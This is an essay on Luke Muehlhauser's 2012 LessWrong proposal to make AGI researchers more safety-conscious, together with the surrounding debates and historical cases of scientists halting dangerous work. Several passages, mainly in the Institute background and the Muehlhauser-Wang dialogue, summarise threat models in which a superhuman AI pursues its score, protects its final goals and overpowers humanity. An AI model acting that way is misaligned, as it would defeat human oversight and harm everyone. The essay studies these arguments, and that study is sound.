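# "Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers": Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 LessWrong post and the debate over outreach

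## What the post proposed and where it came from

Luke Muehlhauser published *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, a one-page post, on LessWrong on 2 June 2012 under the username lukeprog. LessWrong is a discussion site for people interested in human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser was then Executive Director of the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit, and he proposed that the Institute put effort into making AI researchers more worried about what they were building. Another LessWrong writer, Wei Dai, had taken up the same question in April 2012 in "Reframing the Problem of AI Progress".

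Muehlhauser was writing about researchers working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at or above human level. Few researchers had that aim in 2012, and a commenter under the post, CWG, wondered how many LessWrong readers knew what "AGI" stood for. Muehlhauser did not define "safety-consciousness". It combines a belief that one's work could end in catastrophe with a readiness to act on that belief, and a researcher can hold the belief without acting on it.

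### The Institute in 2012

The Institute expected that somebody would build an AGI, possibly within decades, and that the result would be fatal by default. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell summarised its reasoning, as he understood it, in a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In his summary, an AGI would probably have a utility function, a numerical score that it tries to make as high as possible. It would be so much more capable than humans that nobody could stop it from rearranging the world to raise that score. The things humans value are a tiny part of what such a score could reward, so the machine would in effect wipe humanity out unless its makers had chosen the score with great care. The alternative, which the Institute called Friendly AI, was a superhuman AI designed from the start to act on human values.

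Someone who worked out how to make an AI Friendly could either build one or pass the theory on to the people who would. Outreach to researchers is part of the second approach, and the argument for it depends mostly on who was likely to build powerful AI. ChrisHallquist, another commenter under Muehlhauser's post, thought outreach was a very good idea because Google was much more likely than the Institute to do so.

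Karnofsky was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors, and several of his complaints concerned persuasion. One of the Institute's main goals was to raise awareness of AI risk, yet he had never seen it answer his basic objections clearly. It also lacked impressive endorsements. People had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement on record from either agreeing with its specific views. He also thought that its staff spent their time on blog posts and "rationality training", which did not engage the people most likely to be crucial for building AGI. Muehlhauser read a draft and replied that he generally found the complaints either correct or not yet answered in clear writing. About three weeks later, he proposed a programme aimed at those people. The proposal closely matches Karnofsky's complaint, but the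 post does not mention him, so the connection is an inference.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser recalled that the Institute had hired him as a research fellow in September 2011 and that he had no management experience when he took over. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. In 2009, the Institute had a budget of $541,080 and lost $118,803 to theft.

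The choice between warning researchers and doing research had come up a year before the post. In May 2011 Karnofsky telephoned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute, and they published an edited transcript as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn thought the Institute's most important contribution by far was to have pointed out the problem of Friendly AI, because the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of it. Karnofsky asked whether he would rather see the Institute raise awareness or develop tools for the problem. "Clearly tools are more valuable than awareness," Tallinn answered. When Karnofsky asked whether this particular team was capable of building tools yet, Tallinn said only that he would like to see them try. He also said that the world needed many more "safety-conscious research groups", of which he could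 count between two and five. Tallinn was describing whole organisations devoted to the problem, whereas Muehlhauser applied "safety-conscious" to individual researchers whose main work was something else.

### The proposal

The post belongs to a series that Muehlhauser introduced in *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (2012). He wanted to show donors what their money could buy from the Institute, and he promised "a concrete proposal, with cost estimates" in each post. From late May to early June he posted about a scholarly wiki, funding research, short primers, open problems in Friendly AI, and building a research community. On 2 June he published a post about reaching young mathematicians and computer scientists, followed half an hour later by the one about AGI researchers. In the latter he gave no cost estimate and did not say how many researchers he hoped to reach or how the Institute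 would know whether it had succeeded.

He began with something already under way. The Institute was studying scientists who had stopped researching a topic on realising that it might be dangerous, or who had moved into advocacy, activism or ethics because they worried about where their work would lead. He gave three examples:

- Michael Michaud resigned from SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in part because he doubted that trying to contact aliens was safe.
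- Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left the Manhattan Project before the end of the war over the destructive power of nuclear weapons.
- Paul Berg, a biochemist, joined a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms) while nobody yet knew how dangerous the technique was.

From such histories the Institute hoped to learn what makes scientists concerned enough to take action.

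The post then listed other things to do, starting with academic outreach, by which Muehlhauser meant conversations with AGI researchers and papers on "the basics". He had already held at least one such conversation in public, an exchange begun in January 2012 with Ben Goertzel, chairman of the AGI company Novamente and founder of the main conference series on AGI. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts, at Muehlhauser's suggestion, with their agreement that involuntary death is bad, that the right technology could avoid it, and that humanity is on a risky course.

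Muehlhauser named two papers to use in the outreach. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which he wrote with his colleague Anna Salamon, concerns the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves very rapidly. *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and chief theorist. Supporters of the Institute had already sent Karnofsky the Muehlhauser and Salamon paper as the clearest current statement of its position, but it did not persuade him. He objected to its assumption that an AGI would be an agent, a system that acts in the world to reach a goal. He thought a "tool" was more likely and much safer, and gave Google Maps as his model. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a person decides whether to drive it. A commenter on his critique, by contrast, thought Muehlhauser's papers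 argued obvious points and so looked more like outreach than research. Neither reaction is strong evidence of how an AGI researcher would respond to the papers, though Karnofsky was an unusually patient sceptic.

Muehlhauser next lists the scholarly wiki and the short primers on crucial topics, without elaborating, since each had its own post in the series. The last item is open-ended, covering whatever the study of worried scientists and other analyses of human behaviour might suggest.

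Muehlhauser ended by saying that outreach should target highly competent researchers whose work was very relevant to AGI. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who builds computer models of human learning; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London company DeepMind; and Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who was trying to simulate a brain. In the comments, John Maxwell advised the Institute to talk first to the few AI researchers most sympathetic to its position, learn from them, and get their advice on how to persuade the rest.

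Legg, one of the three people whose concern Muehlhauser wanted to raise, had expressed concern publicly the year before the post. In a 2011 question-and-answer session with LessWrong, he said that artificial intelligence could have negative consequences for humanity, but he was still working towards AGI. The New York Times reported the remark when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and a commenter quoted the newspaper in *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a LessWrong thread about the purchase.

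### Moshe Looks

The post originally cited Moshe Looks, an AI researcher at Google, as a success story. Its present text doesn't mention him, but two commenters quoted a sentence in which Muehlhauser described Looks as "head of Google's AGI team" and "now quite safety conscious", and said he supported the Singularity Institute.

JGWeissman asked whether Looks had done anything to make his team's work less dangerous. XiXiDu reported that in January Looks had claimed only to be aware of the Institute, and asked whether he had really described himself as the head of an AGI team. Muehlhauser later gave both commenters the same short reply, linking to an update. According to a commenter in the 2014 thread, he said in October 2012 that Google did not have an AGI team. That may well be the update he linked to.

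An email that Goertzel sent on 19 January 2013 suggests how Looks could be head of a Google AGI team in June that did not exist in October. Goertzel had just visited Google and was describing its AI research to the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Goertzel (2013) wrote in *Google / Kurzweil* that Looks had recently received permission to hire ten to fifteen people for an AGI team under him. Looks hired two. When he recruited a third, the man who processed hires stopped answering his emails, and Looks eventually learned that his project had been cancelled. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had authorised the team and then lost track of it, and others who cared little about AI took back the money. This account is second-hand, and Goertzel warned that he was mixing comments from several sources. But he knew Looks well, as a friend and former employer, and the story fits the other reports. He gave no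 date for the cancellation. If he had the facts right, Google's AGI team never had more than three people, including Looks.

Muehlhauser had some support for describing Looks as "safety conscious". Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that he had heard of Looks urging AI developers at a conference in Oxford to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Like Muehlhauser, Tallinn called Looks the lead AGI developer at Google. Such a remark to an audience of specialists is decent evidence that Looks took the danger seriously. It is compatible with what he told XiXiDu, since Looks could think Yudkowsky was right without wanting to be counted as a supporter of Yudkowsky's employer. But none of these accounts shows that Looks did his work differently because of this concern, which was what JGWeissman had asked.

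### What the proposal takes for granted

For the plan to reduce risk, three things have to be true, and Muehlhauser argued for none of them in the post.

For outreach to work, researchers' concern has to make their research safer. Muehlhauser did not say whether a persuaded Tenenbaum or Markram would resign, slow down, keep results private, or carry on with more safeguards. Michaud and Rotblat resigned, which left their projects to colleagues who worried less. If Goertzel was right, Looks could not keep his team in existence, let alone make it careful. Karnofsky argued instead that a programmer who releases a powerful agent to outrun rivals is already ignoring ordinary caution and would hardly stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy for such people is security, not raising awareness. Hopes were modest even inside the Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research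 Institute in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he had never held out much hope for approaching "a random AGI project". Muehlhauser hand-picked his targets, so this doubt may not apply to them.

Outreach also has to be able to create the concern. Tallinn's case suggests that it can, since he said the Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, but he was a programmer who became a funder, not an AGI researcher. Timtyler, a commenter under the post, saw the plan as propaganda to make competitors slow down. He doubted it would work, because organisations listen to their customers more than to their competitors, and would have appealed to the public instead. Private_messaging, the most hostile commenter, thought competent experts would judge the Institute by how it handled subjects they knew.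 His example was an argument, popular on LessWrong, that the simplest interpretation of quantum mechanics involves many parallel worlds. He considered the argument plainly botched, and much of the thread became a dispute over whether he was right, which somewhat supports his point about how technical readers might respond.

Finally, the outreach must not do more harm than good. Private_messaging expected that it would, by tying a legitimate worry to people whom researchers would take for cranks. Karnofsky's objection applied even if the persuasion succeeded. He believed that the Institute's arguments, once accepted, would increase the risk of catastrophe by steering developers towards Friendly agents and away from tools. The physicist Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had joined the 2011 call and put a more general version of this objection to Tallinn. When Tallinn compared the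 work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what they imagined, and that the steps they thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

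## Whether a worried researcher builds safer AI

On 9 June 2011, a year before Muehlhauser's proposal, the LessWrong user jimrandomh published *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, in which he tried to calculate how much good it would do to persuade AI researchers to take safety seriously. The post drew 110 comments, including a long objection from Yudkowsky. Much of the argument was about whether a researcher's concern makes the research safer, which Muehlhauser later assumed without defending it.

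### The 2011 calculation

The idea came from an evening of brainstorming at a "Rationality Minicamp" the week before. Jimrandomh supposed that any powerful AI will result from a key insight by one researcher, who is equally likely to be anyone in the field. In this model, humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. Persuading a tenth of the field would then remove a tenth of the danger, and the only thing left to estimate is how many researchers a dollar can persuade.

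Some researchers needed nothing more than blog posts, he thought, and had already come round. Others would hold out unless somebody who really cared about safety befriended them for years. The money would go on the people in between, who would change their minds if machine learning and computer science journals carried a hundred good papers on safety by many different authors. He guessed that these people made up 30% of the field, put the risk from AI at 10%, and priced a paper at $100,000, his estimate of what a graduate student costs for a year. The reduction in risk per dollar is then

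0.10 × 0.30 ÷ (100 × 100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹

or three chances in a billion. Jimrandomh multiplied this by the seven billion people then alive and got "a little over two" expected lives saved per dollar. The right answer is 21. All hundred papers would cost $10 million and save 210 million lives in expectation, at about five cents each.

Even the smaller number made him suspicious of the model. He noted that researchers work in groups, and that a safety culture might develop without anyone paying for it. But he thought outreach would remain an extraordinarily good use of charitable money unless its estimated cost-effectiveness fell by a further factor of at least a thousand, and he could not find a reason to reduce it that much. With the arithmetic corrected, a thousandfold reduction would put the cost at about $48 a life.

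The model's inputs are weak. A commenter objected that jimrandomh had given no argument for the 10%, and asked why 0.000001% was any less plausible. At that figure, saving a life costs about $480,000, and the commenter pointed out that building wells in Africa would save more lives per dollar. The 30% is equally unsupported. When somebody asked for a historical case of people redirecting an academic discipline by paying for a batch of papers, the example given was the tobacco industry, which had funded research to cast doubt on the link between smoking and illness. Jimrandomh also assumed that the first paper persuades as many people as the hundredth. A commenter clarified that a couple of participants had drafted the model and that the Singularity Institute did not advocate it.

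### Concern and competence

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that worrying about Friendly AI does not make a researcher able to build it. Friendly AI would require a system that stays stable while it improves itself, with goals that its makers understand and actually want. The methods might be completely different from those behind the original breakthrough, and the person who made that breakthrough might not be good enough to start again. He wrote that showing concern is easy, because "you just put on a look of grave concern", but getting someone to abandon an idea they are excited about is far harder. If concern were enough, he would have put nearly all his effort into publicity and academia instead of trying to assemble a research team.

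A researcher who gives up also leaves the work to the next researcher. Yudkowsky compared the situation to dealing through a deck of cards in which the ace of spades ends the world and the ace of hearts is a Friendly AI. He argued that the ace of spades will eventually turn up unless the people working on Friendly AI finish first, and that academic persuasion only gains time, "and not very much of that".

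A small extension of jimrandomh's model gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose that 30% of researchers would step aside after making the breakthrough, and that another researcher, chosen at random, would make it next. There is a 30% chance that the first one steps aside, a 9% chance that the first two do, and under 3% that the first three do. If each researcher who steps aside gives the world one extra turn, it gains less than half a turn on average. If 90% would step aside, it gains nine. The time each turn adds depends on how closely rivals follow each other, and one commenter offered nuclear weapons as a guide. The first five powers got them in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. With four years between turns, winning over 30% of the field would delay disaster by less than two years on average.

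The same commenter thought that even this was too favourable to safety, because the first project to succeed would not be a random one. Commercial or military competition would push projects to trade safety for speed, so reckless projects were more likely to finish first. The commenter also called it "fairly heroic" to assume that safety-conscious researchers always succeed in making their AI safe. If safety were that easy, any group sophisticated enough to build an AI would presumably take the precautions once it saw that it was making real progress. On this reasoning, concern makes the most difference when precautions work but are so demanding that only a worried group would take them.

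Another commenter, GuySrinivasan, put numbers on the objections and called some of them crazy. He first asked how often a careful researcher could keep the lead long enough to turn an insight into a Friendly AI. He thought it 89% likely that the insight would be an idea "whose time has come", which others would soon have too, so restraint would gain a few years at most. He also allowed a 35% chance that Friendly AI was impossible or vastly harder than ordinary AI. Together these estimates cut the benefit about tenfold. He then estimated that perhaps 2% of the persuaded researchers would be careful in a way that had a 50% chance of working, another 10% would have a 10% chance, and the rest would have about a 1% chance. The average is about 3%, which cuts the benefit about thirtyfold more.

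Applying the two cuts to the corrected sum leaves 0.07 lives per dollar, or about $14 a life. So outreach still looks very cheap after accounting for Yudkowsky's objection, if one accepts the 10% and the 30%. A commenter on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* wanted a larger reduction and would have applied the whole missing thousandfold penalty at this step. Taking safety seriously protects people from toxic chemicals and viruses because they are well understood and pose a single, predictable risk, but the commenter did not expect a truly general AI to be like that.

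GuySrinivasan's second cut partly reflects the difference between believing in a danger and acting on it. One commenter admitted finding 30% plausible only as the share of researchers who would come to believe that safety was very important. People then imagined that all 30% would behave like the most committed converts. A commenter, apparently jimrandomh, replied to Yudkowsky that a safety-conscious researcher would hand the whole project over to experts in Friendliness rather than just spend a few extra days on safety features before switching the machine on. Nobody seems to have asked whether Moshe Looks, Muehlhauser's example of a researcher who had become safety-conscious, would have handed over a project.

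Looks may not have had the authority to hand anything over. A commenter in the 2011 thread argued that organisations, not individuals, would build a superintelligence, so the message should go to the managers and directors who decide what the machine is for. Goertzel's account of how others at Google took back the money for Looks's team supports this. But managers may not be easier to persuade, and the same commenter thought corporations were "just not that risk-averse".

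### Persuading people to do the research

A commenter replied to Yudkowsky that the main benefit of persuasion would be to bring mainstream AI researchers into the work on Friendly AI, whether or not it made them think twice about their own projects. Universities employed far more clever people than the Institute ever would, and already had ways of paying them to study whatever they found interesting. In Yudkowsky's card game, recruiting them would speed up the search for the ace of hearts. It would also make gaining time more worthwhile, since extra time is useful only if somebody uses it. The reply apparently from jimrandomh agreed that academics could do much of the necessary research "if only they thought it was worthwhile".

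It was less clear that worried researchers would have enough to do. One commenter could imagine ten papers warning that AGI was dangerous, but wondered what the eleventh would add. Another suggested writing about problems one step removed, such as whether a particular way of giving a machine goals is stable, or how to test a program behind a fake network connection. Such papers might even persuade better than direct warnings. But the Institute had struggled to produce the papers listed for its 2010 "Research Challenge" fundraising drive. A commenter who went through the list blamed the delays on over-optimism about how easily skilled people would make progress. An outside author had never delivered one of the papers, and a second paper needed a publisher after its conference fell through.

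In the thread's most pessimistic forecast, a commenter promised at least $10 for every peer-reviewed paper on AI safety and doubted having to pay even once in the next 50 years. Journals and conferences now publish such papers regularly. Yudkowsky was right that worrying about AI safety does not make a researcher good at it, but he underrated academic persuasion if it helped bring the people now writing these papers into the field.

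Concern can also be necessary but not sufficient. An Effective Altruism Forum post introducing the preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* warns that most safety measures become box-ticking where people do not care about safety, as when car companies cheat on emissions tests. Among people who do care, audits and standards can help. On this view, a worried researcher contributes mainly by making other precautions work, and a model in which concern saves the world by itself omits this contribution.

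### What Wei Dai wanted researchers to worry about

Wei Dai thought researchers could accept the usual warning and still see no reason to change what they did. He began *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, published on 12 April 2012, with Stuart Armstrong's paraphrase of a typical AI researcher, who finds the subject fascinating and wishes Armstrong luck, but is glad that "my own research has no chance of producing a super intelligent AGI".

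Dai thought the phrase "AI risk" encouraged this response by calling to mind an asteroid or a physics experiment gone wrong, so that researchers conclude their work is fine as long as it is unlikely to destroy the Earth immediately. He had already objected to the phrase in *against “AI risk”*, arguing that it assumed the dangers and opportunities were all about AI before anyone had done the analysis. He also thought dwelling on a single doomsday scenario made the Institute and LessWrong look like a doomsday cult.

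Dai now described the real problem as how to build or become a superintelligence that shares human values. This seemed very difficult, and advances in AI set the deadline for solving it. He therefore considered any progress bad if it brought the deadline closer without contributing to the solution, even if the progress was slow and steady and no single step was dangerous. Dai thought this framing avoided several distracting arguments, such as whether an AI would improve itself explosively. To dismiss the problem, a sceptic would have to show that even a modest superintelligence is impossible, show that the future will turn out close to the best possible if everyone just pushes ahead with their own research, or admit to not caring much about the far future.

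If Dai was right, a worried researcher has to do much more than jimrandomh supposed. In the 2011 model, someone can work on AI for decades and save the world by being careful at the end. Dai saw those decades of work as harmful, because a researcher who becomes worried and adds safeguards but otherwise carries on as before still brings the deadline closer.

A commenter asked what a typical researcher who accepted all this was supposed to do next, and thought it absurd to expect such a person to quit and work on the foundations of value. The researcher could change topics within AI, but it is hard to tell in advance which topics will advance capabilities. The field also rewards impressive demonstrations, so researchers who avoid the work that leads to them end up in less prestigious jobs, with less influence over the best students of the next generation. Careful people would thus lose their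 say in what the field does.

Dai replied with five suggestions:

- persuade more AI researchers to lend their credibility to the argument against AI progress, and to support projects for reaching a good outcome;
- convince the most promising researchers, especially young ones, to choose other careers;
- hire the most promising researchers to work in secret;
- take the argument to funding agencies and policymakers;
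- publicise it widely enough that the most promising people never enter AI.

None of these tells a researcher how to do an ordinary AI job more safely. The commenter pointed out that they did not address the difficulty of leaving "a line of retreat" for people who come to believe that their work does harm. The number of younger researchers who took the arguments seriously seemed to have grown substantially, but it was not clear how they should act. The most promising approach was to let them express their new beliefs in their work, using skills they already had, without ruining their careers. Dai admitted that he had missed the point and called it "a hard problem".

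Other commenters objected to the suggestions themselves. One thought that asking researchers to give up AI would have almost no effect, especially if the people asking meant to develop it themselves, and that secret progress was the worst kind because mistakes would go uncaught. Dai explained that he meant secrecy for brilliant researchers who accepted the argument but could not bear to give up their life's work. Another commenter asked where "AI progress" begins, and whether it includes statistics or self-driving cars. Dai could find no natural boundary. He said the argument extended even to computer hardware, so anyone it covered could ask why he was picking on them, and he was not sure what to do about that.

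Dai acted on his own argument. He had turned down offers to co-author academic papers on updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of rational choice that he originated, and had argued against publishing them, although he would have liked to see his name in print. He hoped only to slow AI down somewhat. His example shows that a person can give something up out of concern, but refusing publications would be much harder for a young academic who needs them to get a job.

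The career objection is much weaker in 2026 than it was in 2012. AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind now pay people to work full-time on safety, as do the British government's AI Security Institute and non-profits such as Redwood Research. A worried machine learning researcher who gets one of these jobs can use the same skills and often keep publishing, which is close to what the commenter asked for. But there are far fewer of these jobs than jobs in capabilities research, and they don't help a researcher who stays in capabilities. Yudkowsky's objection also still applies, since somebody else can fill the post that a worried researcher leaves.

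When Yudkowsky later asked Dai whether he had a concrete alternative to the Institute's plans, Dai's list still included "academic outreach on the dangers of AGI progress", alongside research on strategy and efforts to enhance human intelligence. In the same exchange, Dai remarked that AGI researchers were never convinced that their own work was harmful. Yudkowsky had some sympathy with them, because scientific research so rarely backfires that he had taken years to accept that this kind could. Anyone attempting Dai's version of outreach would have to overcome the presumption that research does not backfire, which Armstrong's typical researcher had not begun to question.

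### How late safety can come

How much a researcher's attitude matters also depends on whether somebody else can make the system safe afterwards. In the October 2013 strategy conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful AI "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly one. He thought a project would need a level of concern "way, way beyond" anything he saw at the time, and would need to work that way from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees about behaviour choose a very different architecture from the one they would use if they only wanted to solve the problem easily. He expected the easiest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs.

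Dario Amodei asked whether the requirement extended to an AI's components. He imagined engineers at a company like Google building an excellent vision system without thinking about safety or being able to see exactly how it worked, and doubted that an AI containing it would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He was happy to use a well-understood statistical learning algorithm inside a Friendly AI, as long as it only formed beliefs about the world. He worried about the parts that choose actions, and above all about those that control how the system rewrites itself, where one error could permanently change its purpose. He thought an engineer could reuse pieces of an unsafe AI but probably could not make the whole system Friendly afterwards.

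That concession reduces the number of people whose concern matters. If Yudkowsky was right, most AI researchers could keep building components without thinking about catastrophe, as long as whoever designed the complete system was extremely careful. Under Dai's argument, those researchers' concern still matters, because a better component can also bring the deadline closer.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, was less convinced that safety had to come first. He said that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a system's development they can add it. Building it in from the start requires the least technical work, "but at the cost of much more outreach", since the developers have to want it from the beginning. Yudkowsky's pessimism about adding safety later therefore makes persuasion more important, even though he had little faith in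 persuasion and preferred to gather people who would do the research themselves.

Muehlhauser had moved in the same direction at the beginning of 2013, within a year of proposing the outreach to AGI researchers. He switched his focus from strategy to technical research, partly because nobody else seemed likely to do the technical work. The Institute was still running small pilot projects to see what worked in outreach, but he had found that academics responded much better to technical research than to work on strategy.

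## What has led researchers to take a danger seriously

Muehlhauser hoped to learn how to make AI researchers worry by studying scientists who had stopped or redirected their own work. The study seems to have led to a collection of short biographies published on LessWrong in 2013. It runs from Leonardo da Vinci, who kept his submarine designs to himself, to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. It includes Joseph Rotblat and Paul Berg, two of Muehlhauser's three examples, but not the third, Michael Michaud.

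### Scientists who changed course

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because, like Leó Szilárd, he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one. Then General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. In 1944 it became apparent that Germany would not have a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. Muehlhauser attributed the resignation to the destructive power of nuclear weapons, but Rotblat had known about that when he joined, and he left after losing his reason for accepting it. Some AI researchers likewise think AGI is dangerous but want to build it before somebody worse does, and hearing more about the danger might not change their minds.

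Joy is closer to what Muehlhauser had in mind, because reading changed Joy's views. At a conference in 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil, who gave him a preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Its discussion of AI's risks alarmed him, and other books, including one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, added to his worry. He began to wonder whether his whole career had been preparing for a world in which machines replace people. In 2000 he published a widely read warning in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". But Joy was known for his work on operating systems, so he could act on his worry without giving up an AI research programme.

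Most of the other twentieth-century scientists in the collection reacted to weapons that already existed, but an AGI researcher in 2012 had nothing comparable to react to. Lewis Fry Richardson abandoned meteorology when the military wanted his work on turbulence for spreading poison gas. The botanist Arthur Galston campaigned against Agent Orange after learning that the US military had developed it from his research. After Hiroshima, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, refused to send an old paper to a researcher at an aircraft company.

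Michaud's case is the hardest to learn from, because lukeprog did not explain how Michaud came to doubt that contacting aliens was safe. More is known about how others in SETI responded to the same worry. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, traces a dispute that began around 2005 over deliberately sending messages into space in its article *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a broadly representative international body should decide whether to send them. The principle never took effect, and somebody sent another message as late as 2017.

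The collection contains little about people like these, who heard a warning and carried on, because the Institute looked for scientists who had acted. Joy changed course after reading Kurzweil's book, but nobody counted the engineers who read it and went back to work. A list of converts can show that persuasion is possible, but not how often it works or whether the things that moved the converts also reached many people who ignored them. In the one failure the collection includes, the chemist Clara Immerwahr tried many times to talk her husband, Fritz Haber, out of developing chemical weapons.

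Researchers can also be reasonable to carry on. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, reportedly said he would stop if the chance exceeded about three in a million. The calculations satisfied him, and the physicist Hans Bethe later said that ignition was impossible. AI Impacts points out that AI researchers have no agreed calculation of this kind, so they cannot settle disagreements about the danger in the same way.

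### How Paul Berg came to stop

Berg's case is the best documented, and it includes people who responded to the same warning in different ways. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his Stanford laboratory, attended a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor. She described a plan to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, feared that the result might give people cancer and telephoned Berg. He and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a public warning but never sent it (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*).

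Katja Grace later examined the episode for MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, to see what it might teach people worried about AI. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) broadly confirms the story that Berg's colleagues persuaded him. He reacted to Pollack with some annoyance and disbelief, talked to other scientists, and eventually put the experiment on hold. According to the historian Doogab Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), Berg at first saw no real danger and suspended the work only that winter, after consulting the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. By then his laboratory had made the combined DNA, though nobody had put it into a living cell. A fellow specialist's objection to one particular experiment thus took about half a year to persuade Berg, who checked it with people he trusted before accepting it.

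Mertz needed much less time. She had taken a course at MIT on the social dangers of genetic engineering and already doubted that scientists should be developing it. She told Berg that she would not pursue the project. John Morrow, another student in the laboratory, had watched this happen. In 1973, he joined Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in cloning frog DNA in bacteria, without Berg's knowledge. Yi reports that Morrow thought this DNA much less likely to raise safety concerns. The warning had changed which gene he used, but he still did the kind of experiment Mertz had given up.

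In July 1974, Morrow's success helped prompt a committee led by Berg to call for a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Grace found that everyone observed it, including scientists who disagreed with it. The scientists were motivated partly by concern about the organisms, but many also wanted to regulate themselves before the government did. On the last night of the 1975 Asilomar conference, held to decide what should follow the moratorium, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists if their research injured somebody. His talk frightened the audience, and Grace thinks it encouraged them to agree on restrictions the next day.

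The scientists also did not have to believe that disaster was likely before taking the danger seriously. Berg recalled in 2015 that his committee thought the experiments probably carried "little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium and soon turned against it.

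Grace also describes a bias that would make outreach harder. Berg, Watson and the biochemist Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his own concerns if they had threatened his work. Armstrong's typical AI researcher, who was glad that his own research could not produce a superintelligence, may have been doing the same thing.

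The biologists had advantages that the Singularity Institute lacked. They were worried about experiments that anyone in the field could already do, and some of the field's leaders were among those raising the alarm. Even so, such restraint is unusual. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* counts only six historical cases that somewhat resemble AI development. Self-governance was more likely where the risk was salient, the field was small, credentialed scientists gave their support, and the government looked ready to step in. AGI research in 2012 was a small field, but it met few of the other conditions.

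### Muehlhauser's attempt to persuade Pei Wang

Muehlhauser had argued with an AGI researcher in public two months before he proposed the outreach. Pei Wang worked at Temple University and was chief executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, wrote to each other from 7 to 20 April. They began with a list of shared beliefs, including that AGI was likely this century, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. Wang accepted the list, depending on what "AGI" meant. Muehlhauser then suggested that someone who believed all this should want to speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research. Wang replied that this was wrong, for four reasons:

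- It relied on a speculative idea of AGI that most AGI researchers did not share, and he believed nobody would ever build such a system.
- Only AI research could show which kinds of AGI were possible, and banning research over imaginary risks would do as much harm as risky research.
- If intelligence is the ability to adapt, a friendly AI will come mainly from "proper education, not proper design". Nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.
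- Yudkowsky's approach to Friendly AI had serious conceptual problems, and most AGI researchers did not accept it. They had ignored it because they had not bothered to criticise it.

Much of the disagreement was over whether an AI would keep the goals its designers gave it. Wang held that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or resources, so it keeps forming new goals from experience, and these need not follow from the original ones. Muehlhauser agreed that an AI would change its intermediate goals, but he thought an advanced AI would protect its final goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He took this argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Wang could not access Bostrom's paper and guessed that it made additional assumptions. He had no time to review another of the Institute's papers in detail. On 20 April he wrote that they had made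 their beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would not use their time efficiently.

Wang agreed from the start that AGI could be dangerous. Muehlhauser failed to convince him that anyone knew enough to make it safe in advance, or had grounds to ask others to slow down. Muehlhauser also conceded a lot, including that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time. A commenter pointed out a gap in Wang's position. If making an AGI safe is like raising a child, people should hesitate to build one, since they often raise children badly. Wang's argument was a reason not to spend money on safety research, but it gave no reason to keep funding capabilities.

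Wang's idea of education has held up well. Developers now shape AI systems largely through training, which is closer to education than to a set of goals written beforehand. But they were able to do useful safety research without first finishing an AGI, which Wang had thought would be necessary.

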